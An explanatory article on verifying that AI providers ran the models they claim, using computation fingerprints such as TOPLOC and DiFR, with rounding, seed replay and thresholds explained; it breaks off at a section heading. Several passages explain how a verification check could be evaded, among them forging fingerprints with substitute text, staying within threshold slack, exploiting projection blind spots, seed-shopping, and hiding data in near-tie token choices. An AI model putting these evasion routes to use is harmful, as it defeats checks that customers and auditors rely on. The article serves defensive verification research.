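# Computation fingerprints of AI outputs and what they can prove

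## What a computation fingerprint records, and why rerunning a model rarely gives identical numbers

A computation fingerprint is a compact record tied to an AI model's output. Someone can later compare it with a fresh run of the process that supposedly produced that output. Depending on the scheme, the record holds a digest of numbers from inside the model, the seed for its random choices, or a mathematical proof. The provider runs the model and makes claims about how it ran. The verifier, who may be a customer, an auditor or a regulator, checks those claims without having watched the run.

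A computation fingerprint records how a particular reply was produced, unlike two related ideas with similar names. A watermark is a pattern that a provider adds to text so that others can recognise it as machine-made, and a model-ownership fingerprint is a trait by which a developer recognises copies of its own model.

Such records are needed because of how companies sell language models. A customer picks a model by name, sends a prompt over the internet and gets text back. The text does not show which weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) the provider loaded, how many bits it stored them in, or what instructions it added to the prompt. A provider might also send only one request in ten to a cheaper model, a partial swap that "is invisible in any single response" (*API-TAIL*, 2026). Quality varies even among hosts that nominally run the same weights. *So you want to use OpenRouter?*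 (Moustafa, 2026) reproduces a scoreboard from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to competing hosts. In September 2026, the model DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 90% on a test of hard science questions when its developer hosted it and 75% when another company did.

Two incidents from 2025 show how hard it is to find the cause from outside. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi K2 model, had released K2's weights openly, and many companies sold access to it. Moonshot began comparing their services with its own by looking at when the model issued tool calls, which are requests to run an outside program such as a search engine. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a paper on verification methods, reports that some companies' services reached only 61–72% similarity to Moonshot's on these statistics.

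That figure needs some care, because even a faultless vendor would not have reached 100%. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* gives results for November 2025 on 4,000 requests, using a newer similarity score. When Moonshot ran its official service repeatedly and compared the runs, the average score was only 76% for one version of K2 and 84% for another, because the model picks its words partly at random. A low score also doesn't necessarily mean that a vendor swapped the model. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer who ran K2 on vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, and got 218 valid tool calls where Moonshot's own service made more than 1,200. The weights were correct, and the problem was mainly that the software left out a marker that opens the assistant's turn in the prompt. After repairs to the prompt format, the count rose to about 1,000. *Rebuilding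 the "Chain of Trust"* describes Moonshot's later tests of other hosts, which found widespread differences from the official service.

The other incident began in late August 2025, when Anthropic deployed new code for choosing words in its Claude models. The code exposed a compiler fault on some of the chips that serve Claude, and under certain settings the most probable next word was sometimes excluded. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* dates the repair to 4 September for Claude Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3. A separate misconfiguration caused the Thai and Chinese characters that appeared in some English replies, though Karvonen and colleagues attribute them to this bug as well. Anthropic's routine evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. In April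 2026 users again complained of worse answers, but they had no way to tell whether the cause was the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced that problem to changes in the products around the model, which did not affect the computation itself.

### How a model produces a token

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To choose the next token, the software performs a forward pass. It turns every token so far into a vector (a list of numbers) and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies them by weights and mixes in information from earlier tokens. The vectors that the layers compute are called activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, the vector for one token has 4,096 numbers. The model uses the last layer's activations to compute the logits, one score for every token in its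 vocabulary.

The software then has to pick a token. It can convert the logits ℓ into probabilities with the formula

pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ / T)

where T, the temperature, controls how evenly the probability spreads over the candidates. At temperature zero the software simply takes the token with the highest logit, which engineers call greedy decoding. Above zero it draws at random, often after discarding the least likely candidates. The random numbers come from a generator that starts from a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. Identical logits and an identical seed therefore lead to the same token. The new token joins the text, and the next forward pass begins.

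This work has two phases. In prefill, the software runs all the prompt's tokens through the layers together, because they are all available in advance, and keeps some intermediate results for later use. In decode, it generates the reply one token at a time, since each token depends on the ones before it. Decoding uses the chip inefficiently because the hardware must fetch the model's weights from memory again at every step to do a rather small amount of arithmetic, so it is idle much of the time, waiting for data.

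A verifier can skip decode, the slow phase, because the reply already exists. The verifier feeds the prompt and reply to the model as one long prompt, and a single prefill returns the activations and logits at every position. Karvonen and colleagues put prefill throughput at three to five times that of decode. Running the claimed computation again on the recorded input and output is usually called replay, and this speedup is a large part of what makes it practical.

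Prefill and decode carry out the same mathematics with different sequences of operations on the chip, so their results seldom agree to the last bit. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Vosti*. They ran vLLM in its default mode to generate replies with Llama 3.1 8B, then had it process the same texts by prefill, and compared the logits position by position. Only 53 of 384 pairs were identical. For Gemma 3 4B, only 5 of 384 were. Nobody had cheated in these runs, and the model, software and type of chip were the same on both sides.

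### Rounding, and the order of addition

Computers store a model's numbers in floating point, a binary version of scientific notation with a fixed number of significant digits. Language models commonly use bf16, a format that takes 16 bits per number and keeps 8 significant binary digits, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only the even whole numbers.

Suppose a chip adds 256, 1 and 1 in bf16. If it works from the left, 256 + 1 makes 257, which lies halfway between two values that bf16 can hold, and the standard rule for ties rounds it to 256. Adding the second 1 gives 256 again. If the chip adds the small numbers first, 1 + 1 makes 2, and 256 + 2 makes 258, which bf16 holds exactly. Floating-point addition, unlike ordinary addition, is therefore not associative, meaning that the grouping of the terms can change the result. GPUs usually keep running totals in a 32-bit format and round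 to bf16 only when they store a result, but grouping can also change 32-bit sums, in less significant digits.

A forward pass consists largely of long sums, and their order changes from one run to another because of other people's requests. A popular explanation is that a GPU has many units working at once, which might finish in an unpredictable order. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines, rejects this explanation for language models. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave the same result every time, to the last bit.

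A server groups requests into a batch and processes them together, and the size of the batch varies with demand. The kernels, the small programs that run on the GPU, divide up their sums according to the batch size. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four numbers, a, b, c and d. If the batch holds one request, one unit adds a and b while another adds c and d, and the kernel combines the halves as (a + b) + (c + d). If the batch holds four requests, there is enough work to give each unit whole rows, and a unit adds the four numbers one after another. Both methods are correct, but they can round differently, so the same prompt can give different numbers when the server is busier.

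Most of these differences are tiny, but they matter when two candidate tokens have nearly equal scores. Thinking Machines asked a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, generating 1,000 tokens per reply with greedy decoding, which involves no random choice. The runs produced 80 distinct replies, the most common of which occurred 78 times. All 1,000 replies agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Further splits followed because each chosen token affects the ones after it. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that in models that reason at length before answering, early rounding differences can lead to a different chain of thought and a different final answer.

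Thinking Machines fixed this by writing batch-invariant kernels, which add up each request's numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 replies were identical. These kernels are slower, because no single order is fastest for every batch size. In a test with a smaller Qwen model on one GPU, the time to serve 1,000 requests rose from 26 seconds to 42.

Later estimates of how much deterministic inference slows a server vary widely. Zhao and colleagues found that batch-invariant kernels can cut throughput by up to 74%, and in January 2026 *LLM-42* (2026) described deterministic inference as largely confined to debugging and verification. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese model, describes purpose-built kernels with minimal overhead. *Detent* (2026), from November, reports speeds close to those of ordinary vLLM and its rival SGLang,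 so the slowdown may not remain the main obstacle for long.

A deterministic mode has to handle more than changes in batch size, because server software may also split a long prompt into pieces or reuse stored results from an earlier request. vLLM and SGLang both now offer such a mode, and Qin and colleagues tested each in two configurations. On Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's mode passed every comparison. On Gemma 3 4B, all four configurations showed mismatches in every category of test, and in one vLLM configuration prefill and decode agreed on only 5 of 384 pairs. Qin and colleagues' own engine, which they designed around a formal proof, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. But these guarantees apply only to one fixed combination of hardware and software, and a verifier often has neither the provider's chips nor its code.

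### Hashes and commitments

If every honest rerun gave identical bits, a standard cryptographic hash function would settle most disputes. It turns data of any length into a short string, often 32 bytes. Nobody can feasibly find two inputs that give the same string, and even a slight change to the input gives a completely different one. The provider would hash the activations behind a reply and hand over the string. The verifier would rerun the computation, hash the new activations and check whether the strings match.

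This plan fails because of rounding differences. If even one of 4,096 numbers differs in its last bit, the two hashes will be completely different, and the verifier learns only that something differed. An honest provider with a busier server gets the same result as a dishonest one using another model. In *TOPLOC*, Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to VeriSplit, an earlier scheme that hashed activations. Rounding the numbers more coarsely before hashing does not solve the problem. A few of the thousands of numbers will still fall close to a boundary between rounded values, and some of those will round to a different value in the rerun.

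Hashes work well on data that nobody has to recompute, such as a model's weights, which are stored in a file whose bits stay the same. A provider can publish a hash of that file, usually with a secret random string mixed in so that outsiders cannot test guesses about its contents. The result is a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. If the provider later reveals the weights, or proves something about them, everyone can be sure that they have not changed since the hash was published.

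For activations and logits, most designs take one of two approaches. Some measure the distance between the original and recomputed numbers, and accept small differences as benign numerical noise. Others try to reproduce the rounding errors exactly. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that this is possible because results normally match bit for bit when the hardware, software and batch size are the same.

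### Four claims

A successful check supports a claim about how an output was produced, but readers can easily think it supports a stronger one. Separating four claims helps avoid this mistake, and a televised lottery draw can illustrate them.

- The consistency claim is that the stated computation could have produced this output and fingerprint. Six different numbers between 1 and 49 could have come out of the lottery machine.
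- The generation claim is that the computation did produce the output, including the random choice of tokens. The balls really came out that night, and no official wrote down six numbers of his own.
- The identity claim is that the provider used the weights and settings that it advertised, or that someone had tested or approved. The machine in the studio was the one that the inspectors had certified.
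- The completeness claim is that the system did no other, undeclared computation. Nobody held a second draw in the back room.

An activation fingerprint can show that a text is consistent with a model, but not that the model generated it. A dishonest provider can write any text, run it through the genuine model by prefill, and record the resulting activations. A verifier who replays the text will find a match even though the model generated none of the words. Karvonen and colleagues therefore say that such a fingerprint proves "reconstructability" but not "generation authenticity".

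Most paying customers care mainly about whether they are getting the model they paid for. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of unofficial resellers, found an endpoint sold as OpenAI's GPT-5 whose answers matched GLM-4-9B, a much smaller open model. *AgentProv* (2026) reports that 45.8% of endpoints failed the audit's identity checks. A replay can support a claim about which model was used only if the verifier knows which weights the model's name refers to, either because the weights are public or because the provider has committed to them.

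Completeness concerns the machine more than the output. Cankaya considers an agreement between rival states to restrain AI development. An inspector would worry that an operator could slip unreported requests into a batch with the declared ones, because every declared reply could pass its check while the hidden work went on. Each scheme in the following sections is measured against these four claims, and a scheme that gives good evidence for one may give none for another.

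## TOPLOC: a hash of the model's largest internal values

TOPLOC records a small sample of a model's activations while the model generates a reply, so that someone else can recompute and compare them later. Ong and colleagues developed it at Prime Intellect and presented it at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. Prime Intellect trains models with computing power from outside contributors, and it wanted to let anyone with a suitable GPU join its training runs and earn rewards. A contributor who had agreed to run a large model could save money by running a smaller one instead, so the company needed an inexpensive way to detect the substitution.

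Earlier schemes that relied on activations include VeriSplit and *SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024). *SVIP* trained a small network for each model to recognise that model's activations, and on average its test wrongly flagged an honest provider on 3.49% of prompts. TOPLOC needs no training and, unlike VeriSplit's exact hashes, tolerates rounding.

### Building the fingerprint

TOPLOC samples the last hidden state, the vector of activations that the final layer produces for each token. Every earlier layer influences this vector, so a change to the weights, the prompt or the numerical precision should alter it. The provider's software collects the vectors for 32 tokens (131,072 numbers for Llama 3.1 8B) and keeps the 128 numbers with the largest absolute values, along with their positions.

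The provider could send these as a plain list. Each position would take 17 bits and each value 16, for a total of 528 bytes for every 32 tokens. TOPLOC roughly halves this by omitting the positions, which the verifier can recompute.

The software first shortens the positions, because they run up to 131,071 and two bytes can only hold numbers up to 65,535. It divides each position by a number called the modulus and keeps the remainder. Two positions may leave the same remainder, so it tries one modulus after another until all 128 remainders are different. Suppose there were only three positions, 5, 12 and 20. Dividing by 5 leaves remainders of 0, 2 and 0, so the first and third match. Dividing by 6 leaves 5, 0 and 2, so 6 works.

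The software then finds a polynomial that gives the right value at each remainder. Through any three points with different horizontal positions there is exactly one polynomial of degree two or less, and the same holds for 128 points and degree 127. If the values at positions 5, 12 and 20 were 14, 9 and 5, the polynomial would be

P(x) = x² − 4x + 9

because P(5) = 14, P(0) = 9 and P(2) = 5. The provider would send the coefficients 1, −4 and 9, together with the modulus 6. A verifier who wants the value at position 12 divides by 6, gets a remainder of 0 and computes P(0) = 9. A verifier who asks about position 13 gets P(1) = 6, but this number means nothing, because position 13 was not among the three that the provider recorded.

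In the full-sized version, the software reads the 16 bits of each value as a whole number and does its arithmetic modulo a prime, so every coefficient fits in two bytes. The 128 coefficients and the two-byte modulus add up to 258 bytes. The documentation for Ong and colleagues' software library has a smaller example with four values, where each fingerprint is 10 bytes long and starts with the two-byte modulus, 65,497.

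A 2,000-token answer spans 63 blocks of up to 32 tokens, so its fingerprint takes about 16 KB, or roughly 8 bytes per token. Storing the complete hidden states would take about 16 MB.

### Why the largest values

A bf16 number has a sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven mantissa bits. The exponent gives the nearest power of two at or below the number's size, and the mantissa gives the number's position among the 128 equal steps from there to the next power of two. For example, 5 lies between 4 and 8, 32 steps above 4. A small error usually shifts the mantissa by a few steps and doesn't change the exponent.

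Each number in the hidden state comes from long sums in which positive and negative terms partly cancel, so the rounding error depends more on the size of those terms than on the size of the result. Two honest runs might therefore differ by 0.01 in a number near 8, and by the same amount in a number near 0.01. The first difference disappears because bf16 rounds 8.01 to 8, but the second leaves one run with 0.01 and the other with 0.02, which have different exponents.

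Ong and colleagues measured how much this matters by counting exact matches between exponents. When they compared all 4,096 numbers in each vector, 7,495,155 of 8,192,000 exponents matched and 8.5% did not. When they compared only the 128 largest, 254,693 of 256,000 matched and 0.5% did not. The largest values were about 17 times less likely to have a mismatched exponent, so a fingerprint made from them is much steadier than one made from a random sample of the same size.

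### Checking a reply

The verifier replays the reply on the claimed model by prefill and obtains the hidden states for every token. For each block of 32 tokens, the verifier then takes these steps:

1. Find the 128 largest values in the recomputed hidden states and note their positions.
2. Divide each position by the provider's modulus, and evaluate the provider's polynomial at the remainder. This recovers the value that the provider recorded there, if it recorded one.
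3. Compare the exponents of the recovered and recomputed values.
4. Where the exponents agree, count the steps between the two mantissas.

For bf16, Ong and colleagues' verifier rejects the block if more than 38 of the 128 exponents disagree, or if the mantissas differ by a mean of more than 10 steps or a median of more than 8.

If the provider used an unrelated model, most of the largest values will be in different places. The verifier will then evaluate the polynomial at remainders where the provider recorded no value, and get arbitrary 16-bit numbers. An arbitrary number has the right exponent about once in 256 tries, so nearly all of the 128 comparisons will fail.

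Ong and colleagues call TOPLOC a locality-sensitive hash. Unlike a cryptographic hash, this kind of short summary preserves similarity, so inputs that are close to each other have summaries that also count as close. The similarity is not visible in the 258 bytes themselves, because a slight change to one of the 128 values changes nearly every coefficient of the polynomial. Two fingerprints of the same reply can look unrelated until the verifier evaluates them at the right positions.

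### The tests and their limits

Ong and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Prime Intellect's own INTELLECT-1. In the honest cases, they generated and checked replies with the same model and prompt, but changed the type of GPU, the number of GPUs sharing the work, and the attention kernel, which is the program that mixes in information from earlier tokens. These changes should affect only rounding. In the dishonest cases, the model, prompt or precision used to generate the reply differed from what the provider claimed. TOPLOC accepted all the honest runs and rejected all the dishonest ones.

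The strength of this result depends on which alterations were tested. Using another model or adding an instruction to the prompt is fairly easy to detect, because it moves many of the largest values to new positions. A change in numerical precision is harder to detect, and the tests compared 32-bit with 16-bit numbers. Many providers would be more tempted to go from 16 bits to 8, or to compress the intermediate results that the server keeps for earlier tokens. Ong and colleagues list both among the limitations of their method, because the resulting errors may be too similar to those of unaltered runs to tell apart.

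TOPLOC can also be fooled when a provider uses speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model then checks them together in one pass. A dishonest provider could keep every drafted token, even those the check should reject. The fingerprint would still match because the large model had processed the text, although the small model had written it. Prime Intellect acknowledged in *SYNTHETIC-2* (June 2025), its announcement of a later project, that the original TOPLOC could not detect changes of this kind, or a provider that simply fed in text of its own. TOPLOC therefore supports the consistency claim, and also the identity claim when the verifier has the advertised weights. It does not prove generation and has no bearing on completeness.

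Customers could abuse the method too. Some prompts produce larger rounding differences than others, and a customer might search for one that makes an honest provider fail the check, then demand a refund. Ong and colleagues call this unstable prompt mining.

Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) object in *TensorCommitments* that a TOPLOC verifier needs the model's weights and a GPU with enough memory to run them, which rules out most individual customers. In their alternative, the provider commits to its activations and opens a few of them on request, so the customer can check without a GPU. They also object that TOPLOC exposes the model's internal states and so violates the user's privacy. This seems a lesser problem, since anyone who replays a conversation needs its full text anyway, and 128 numbers per block reveal little more. But a customer who asks an outside auditor to run the check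 must also share the conversation with them.

With the right equipment, a verifier can run the check up to 100 times faster than the original inference, according to Ong and colleagues. Karvonen and colleagues give a much smaller advantage for prefill, three- to fivefold. The speedup depends on how efficiently the provider decodes. It is larger when the provider handles only a few requests at once, because much of the provider's GPU then sits idle.

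### TOPLOC in Prime Intellect's training runs

Prime Intellect first relied on TOPLOC at scale in the spring of 2025, when it trained INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Contributors around the world used their own GPUs to generate attempts at math and programming problems, and a trusted cluster used those attempts to update the weights. If a contributor had secretly used a smaller model, the cluster would have trained INTELLECT-2 on that model's attempts instead of its own.

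In *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025), each attempt came with a TOPLOC fingerprint. The contributor's CPU computed the fingerprint while the GPU kept generating, which reduced throughput by about 1%. Trusted validators replayed a random selection of the submitted files, usually finishing within a minute. If a file failed, its contributor was penalized and removed from the run. Contributors could not predict which files would be checked, so even occasional cheating was risky.

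Jaghouar and colleagues added several checks for things the fingerprint does not cover. The most important one looked for text that a small model had written and the large model had only processed. A model generating its own text mostly picks tokens to which it gave a high probability. If a smaller model wrote the text, the large model's probabilities for the chosen tokens form a second cluster near zero. This evidence is statistical, and text from a small model that closely imitates the large one would be harder to detect.

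Two other checks were meant to stop contributors from avoiding work. Longer answers take more computation to generate, so a contributor might cut them short. The validators therefore required each answer either to reach the maximum length or to stop at an end marker to which the model had given a probability above 0.1. Contributors also could not choose easy problems, because a formula assigned problems based on the contributor's address and the current training step. Jaghouar and colleagues do not report how many files failed any of these checks.

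In the next project, SYNTHETIC-2, contributors with 1,253 GPUs produced four million worked answers to reasoning problems. The largest model, DeepSeek-R1-0528, was too big for most of their machines, so Prime Intellect divided it into stages. Each contributor ran some of the layers and sent the activations on to the next contributor. This made checking harder, because a wrong final result could come from any stage. An extended version of TOPLOC tested the final result first and accepted the whole group's work if it passed. If it failed, the validators replayed the stages one by one, found the first faulty one and penalised the contributor who had run it. The extended version also checked the random choice of tokens.

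Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025) reports that checking took a median of 25 times less compute than redoing the inference, averaged across the models. It also reports 37 penalties, which it describes as a false positive rate of 0.000925% (37 divided by four million). If all 37 were false positives, as this wording implies, then every penalty fell on honest work and the company reported no actual cheating. It did not explain how it knew that the work was honest, or say how many answers the validators replayed. If they replayed only a sample, as in INTELLECT-2, the error rate per check was higher.

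These runs are good evidence that TOPLOC can work on a large, mixed collection of hardware without constantly flagging honest contributors. They are much weaker evidence that it catches dishonest ones, because nobody knows how many contributors tried to cheat. The threat of a penalty may have deterred would-be cheaters, or some may have cheated without failing a check. Prime Intellect could have learned more by secretly planting a few cheats and counting how many the validators found.

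### The room that thresholds leave

On average, rounding gave the wrong exponent for fewer than one of the 128 largest values, yet the threshold allows 38. It has to be this high because a verifier who checks millions of blocks will see some honest ones with far more errors than average. Some prompts and hardware combinations produce much larger differences than others, and values near the bottom of the top 128 can drop off the list in one run and return in the next.

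Any threshold that accepts an honest provider's noise also lets a dishonest provider make deliberate changes of the same size, because the verifier compares only the numbers and cannot tell why they differ. In the library's example, Ong and colleagues multiply every activation by 1.01 before running the check. All the exponents still match, and the mantissas differ by one to two steps on average, well within the thresholds of 10 and 8. By the same arithmetic, a 3% increase would move the mantissas by about four to eight steps and push only a few values past the next power of two, so it should normally pass too.

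That change would do little harm, since scaling all the activations equally only makes the model slightly more confident in its most likely tokens. But the thresholds limit the size of a change, and a small change in a carefully chosen direction may do more damage than a larger random one. *The Blind Spots of Detection* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) showed that deviations within the honest range can matter a great deal and that verifiers may fail to trace them to the party responsible.

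Tighter thresholds would leave less room for undetected changes, but they would also reject more honest work, and the right balance depends on the model and hardware. TOPLOC uses the same thresholds for every bf16 model. Karvonen and colleagues found that this makes it miss subtle forms of quantization, which is storing weights or other values with fewer bits to save memory and time.

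## DiFR: comparing compressed activations and replaying the random choices

TOPLOC's uniform thresholds can miss subtle changes, and its fingerprints don't record how the software picked each token. Karvonen and colleagues addressed both weaknesses in November 2025 with two methods called DiFR, short for "divergence from reference". Activation-DiFR compares compressed activations, as TOPLOC does. Token-DiFR checks the choice of tokens, using only the text of the reply and the random seed.

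In both methods, the verifier runs the reply through a trusted copy of the model by prefill and gives each token a score that grows with its distance from the copy's result. A single token's score is rarely conclusive, so the verifier averages the scores over a batch. The verifier must first score some runs known to be honest to learn which averages are suspicious.

### Compressing activations into random sums

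TOPLOC keeps the largest activations and throws the rest away. Activation-DiFR mixes all of them into a few weighted sums. The provider and the verifier use a shared seed to generate the same random matrix P. It has D columns, one for each number in the activation vector (4,096 for Llama 3.1 8B), and k rows, where k might be 8. The rows have length one and are at right angles to one another. For each token, the provider multiplies its activation vector a by this matrix and keeps the k results. The verifier does the same with its own vector â:

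f = Pa,  f̂ = Pâ

The score is the straight-line distance between the two results, ‖f − f̂‖.

Suppose the vector has only four numbers, (3, −1, 2, 0), and the rows of P are (½, ½, ½, −½) and (½, −½, ½, ½). Multiplying P by the vector gives (2, 3), which the provider records. The verifier's GPU rounds differently and gets (3, −1, 2.1, 0.1), which P turns into (2, 3.1). The fingerprints are 0.1 apart, and the full vectors are 0.14 apart. Halving the number of dimensions halves the squared distance on average. This factor is the same for everyone, so the verifier can ignore it.

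Karvonen and colleagues justify the compression with the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a theorem from 1984. As Freksen (2021) states it in *An Introduction to Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms*, the lemma guarantees that any n vectors can be mapped into m dimensions, with m proportional to log(n)/ε², while changing the squared distance between any two of them by at most a fraction ε. The required m does not depend on the original number of dimensions. A suitably rescaled random projection achieves this with high probability and can be chosen without seeing the vectors, so the parties can fix P before the model generates anything.

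However, the lemma gives only a weak guarantee at the sizes Activation-DiFR uses. After a random projection to k dimensions, the squared distance between two vectors typically has a relative error of about √(2/k). That is 50% for k = 8, and reducing it to 10% would take about 200 dimensions. The method works with far fewer because the verifier does not need accurate distances. Storing the weights in 4 bits changes the activations much more than rounding does, and averaging over several tokens reduces the projection error.

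The lemma also assumes that nobody chose the vectors with P in mind, but here the provider knows P. The eight sums don't change when the activations move in the other 4,088 directions. A provider might therefore look for a cheaper model whose errors lie mostly in those directions. Karvonen and colleagues tested ordinary misconfigurations, not attacks of this kind. A new seed for each request would make such an attack much harder.

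### The cost compared with TOPLOC

For the comparison with TOPLOC, Karvonen and colleagues chose a change that TOPLOC's developers had listed among its limitations. The dishonest provider stores the intermediate results for earlier tokens, called the KV cache, at 8-bit precision instead of 16-bit.

A detector flags a batch of tokens when its score exceeds a threshold. The false positive rate is the share of honest batches that it flags. A lower threshold catches more faulty batches but also flags more honest ones, and the AUC ("area under the curve") summarizes this trade-off in one number. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty batch scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so a perfect detector has an AUC of 1 and random guessing gives 0.5. To keep false accusations against honest providers rare, the paper mostly uses a stricter AUC that counts only thresholds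 with a false positive rate of up to 1%, on a scale where 0.5 still means chance.

The table gives the smallest fingerprints, in bytes per token, that reached each of two levels of the strict AUC. Both methods could save space by recording fewer numbers per token or by skipping tokens.

| Model and GPUs | Activation-DiFR, AUC 0.999 | TOPLOC, AUC 0.999 | Activation-DiFR, AUC 0.9999 | TOPLOC, AUC 0.9999 |
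|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, both parties on H200 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, both parties on H200 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, provider on A100, verifier on H200 | 7.25 | 32 | 30 | 54 |

When both parties had the same type of GPU, Activation-DiFR needed half as many bytes as the other method, and 12 bytes for every 32 tokens were enough for almost perfect detection. With different GPUs, both methods needed far more bytes.

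TOPLOC's fingerprints did reveal the 8-bit cache in this comparison, where Karvonen and colleagues fitted a separate detector for each model instead of using TOPLOC's standard thresholds. Much of the improvement over the released version of TOPLOC must therefore come from calibration, which TOPLOC could use without changing its fingerprints.

### Perfect fingerprints for text from elsewhere

Comparing activations more precisely does not help detect a provider that took the text from somewhere else. Apart from rounding, the activations at any position depend only on the weights and the tokens up to that position. The random choice comes after the last layer and affects later activations only through the token it selects. Running the model on a given text therefore produces the same activations whether that model, a smaller model or a person wrote it.

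This is why a provider can forge a fingerprint by running finished text through the genuine model. The text could come from a cheaper model, or from the genuine model with a hidden instruction to recommend certain products, which the provider then leaves out when it records the activations. One experiment illustrates the gap between the consistency claim and the generation claim. When the correct model generated replies with the wrong random seed, Activation-DiFR had a strict AUC of only 0.51, and using more tokens did not raise it.

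The same argument applies to fingerprints made from the model's output probabilities. *LOGIC* (Singh, 2025) describes a system from Inference.net, a company that rents computing power from GPU owners around the world. For each token, the GPU owner returns the 20 highest log-probabilities, which take 25 to 31 bytes after compression, and the verifier recomputes them at ten random positions. Singh presents this as a defence against owners who process the prompt with the genuine model and then generate the reply with a cheaper one. It catches them if they send the cheaper model's probabilities, but not if they run the finished reply through the genuine model and send those probabilities instead. Karvonen and colleagues therefore count LOGIC among the methods that cannot verify sampling.

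DiFR also answers the objection on economic grounds. The forward pass is the vast majority of the computation in inference, so it is the main thing a cheating provider would want to avoid. To forge a fingerprint, the provider still has to keep the genuine model's weights in memory and run the model over the text, which uses the memory and computation that cheating was supposed to save.

Their own figures for prefill weaken this reply. If prefill is three to five times as fast as decode, a provider that would have spent $10 generating replies with the genuine model can run finished replies through it for about $2 to $3.30. If a small model writes those replies for $1, the fraud costs $3 to $4.30, including the fingerprints. The provider saves less if the substitute is a quantized version of the same model, which costs more to run than a small one. Either way, it still needs memory for the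 genuine weights. The cost also wouldn't deter a provider with another motive, such as slipping advertisements into replies.

### Replaying the random choices

To check how the software chose the tokens, the verifier needs the random numbers behind the choice. vLLM and most other modern inference programs use the Gumbel-max trick, a way of drawing one item at random from a list of scores, which Huijben, Kool and colleagues (2021) survey in *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions*. For every token i in the vocabulary, the software draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and converts it into Gumbel noise, g = −ln(−ln u). It then picks the token with the highest total:

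t = argmaxᵢ (ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ)

where ℓ is the logit and T the temperature. With noise of this particular shape, each token wins exactly as often as the softmax formula requires.

The seed determines all of the noise. A verifier with the same seed can generate the same noise, add it to its own logits and see which token should have won. If t̂ is the verifier's token and t* is the one in the provider's reply, the Token-DiFR score is the gap between their totals:

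δ = (ℓ[t̂] + T·g[t̂]) − (ℓ[t*] + T·g[t*])

Suppose the model is completing "The sky is" and has two candidates, "blue" with a logit of 2.0 and "grey" with 1.9. At temperature 1, their probabilities are about 52% and 48%. The noise generated from the seed is 0.1 for "blue" and 0.5 for "grey", so the totals are 2.1 and 2.4, and the verifier picks "grey". The score is 0 if the provider's reply also has "grey", and 2.4 − 2.1 = 0.3 if it has "blue".

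"Blue" is the likelier word, so nobody could object to it without knowing the seed. Given the seed, rounding could explain "blue" only if it shifted the gap between the two logits by 0.3, and in honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B about one token in a thousand scores that high.

Measuring the gap is better than counting mismatches, because honest runs tend to disagree only when two candidates are nearly tied, and such a mismatch adds almost nothing to the Token-DiFR score. *MarginGate* (2026) found the same pattern in greedy decoding, where changes in batch size rarely altered a token, and did so at near-ties. If the verifier has filtered out the provider's token as too unlikely, the score would be infinite, so Karvonen and colleagues cap the scores to keep a few extreme values from dominating the average.

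Disagreements also do not build up, because the verifier processes the provider's text. It scores a disputed token and then continues from the provider's token. In Thinking Machines' experiment, by contrast, replies that differed over Feynman's birthplace went on to differ in much else.

The forgery that defeats activation fingerprints fails this test because a small model's text will not contain all the tokens that the genuine model would have picked with this noise. To find those tokens, the provider has to run the genuine model and follow its choices, and then the customer gets the right reply. Token-DiFR therefore supports the generation claim. At near-ties, however, a provider can take either token with almost no effect on its score, and could even hide information in the choice. Cankaya objects to approximate matching in general for this reason.

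### Keeping the seeds in step

Token-DiFR requires the provider to accept a seed with each request and to disclose how its software turns the seed into noise. vLLM already accepts seeds, and its sampling code is public. Such code is usually a few dozen lines long. In the version of their paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Karvonen and colleagues add that shared seeds would let a verifier check any logged request long afterward.

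Small differences between programs can break the synchronization. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) gives an example from Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. If its filters leave only one candidate token, Ollama picks it without drawing a random number. A verifier that draws one anyway may stay one random number ahead and apply the wrong noise to the rest of the reply.

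Who chooses the seed also matters. If the customer sets it in the request, the provider has no choice about the noise. But a provider that could report the seed afterwards might try different seeds until the genuine model gave the answer the provider wanted. This would take only a few attempts for a yes-or-no question but would be hopeless for a long reply.

Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check, uses random numbers in a more complicated way. Karvonen and colleagues outlined a solution but did not test it. The provider would record whether each token was an accepted draft, a replacement for a rejected draft, or an extra token from the large model, and the verifier would replay both models.

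### Tests on honest and faulty runs

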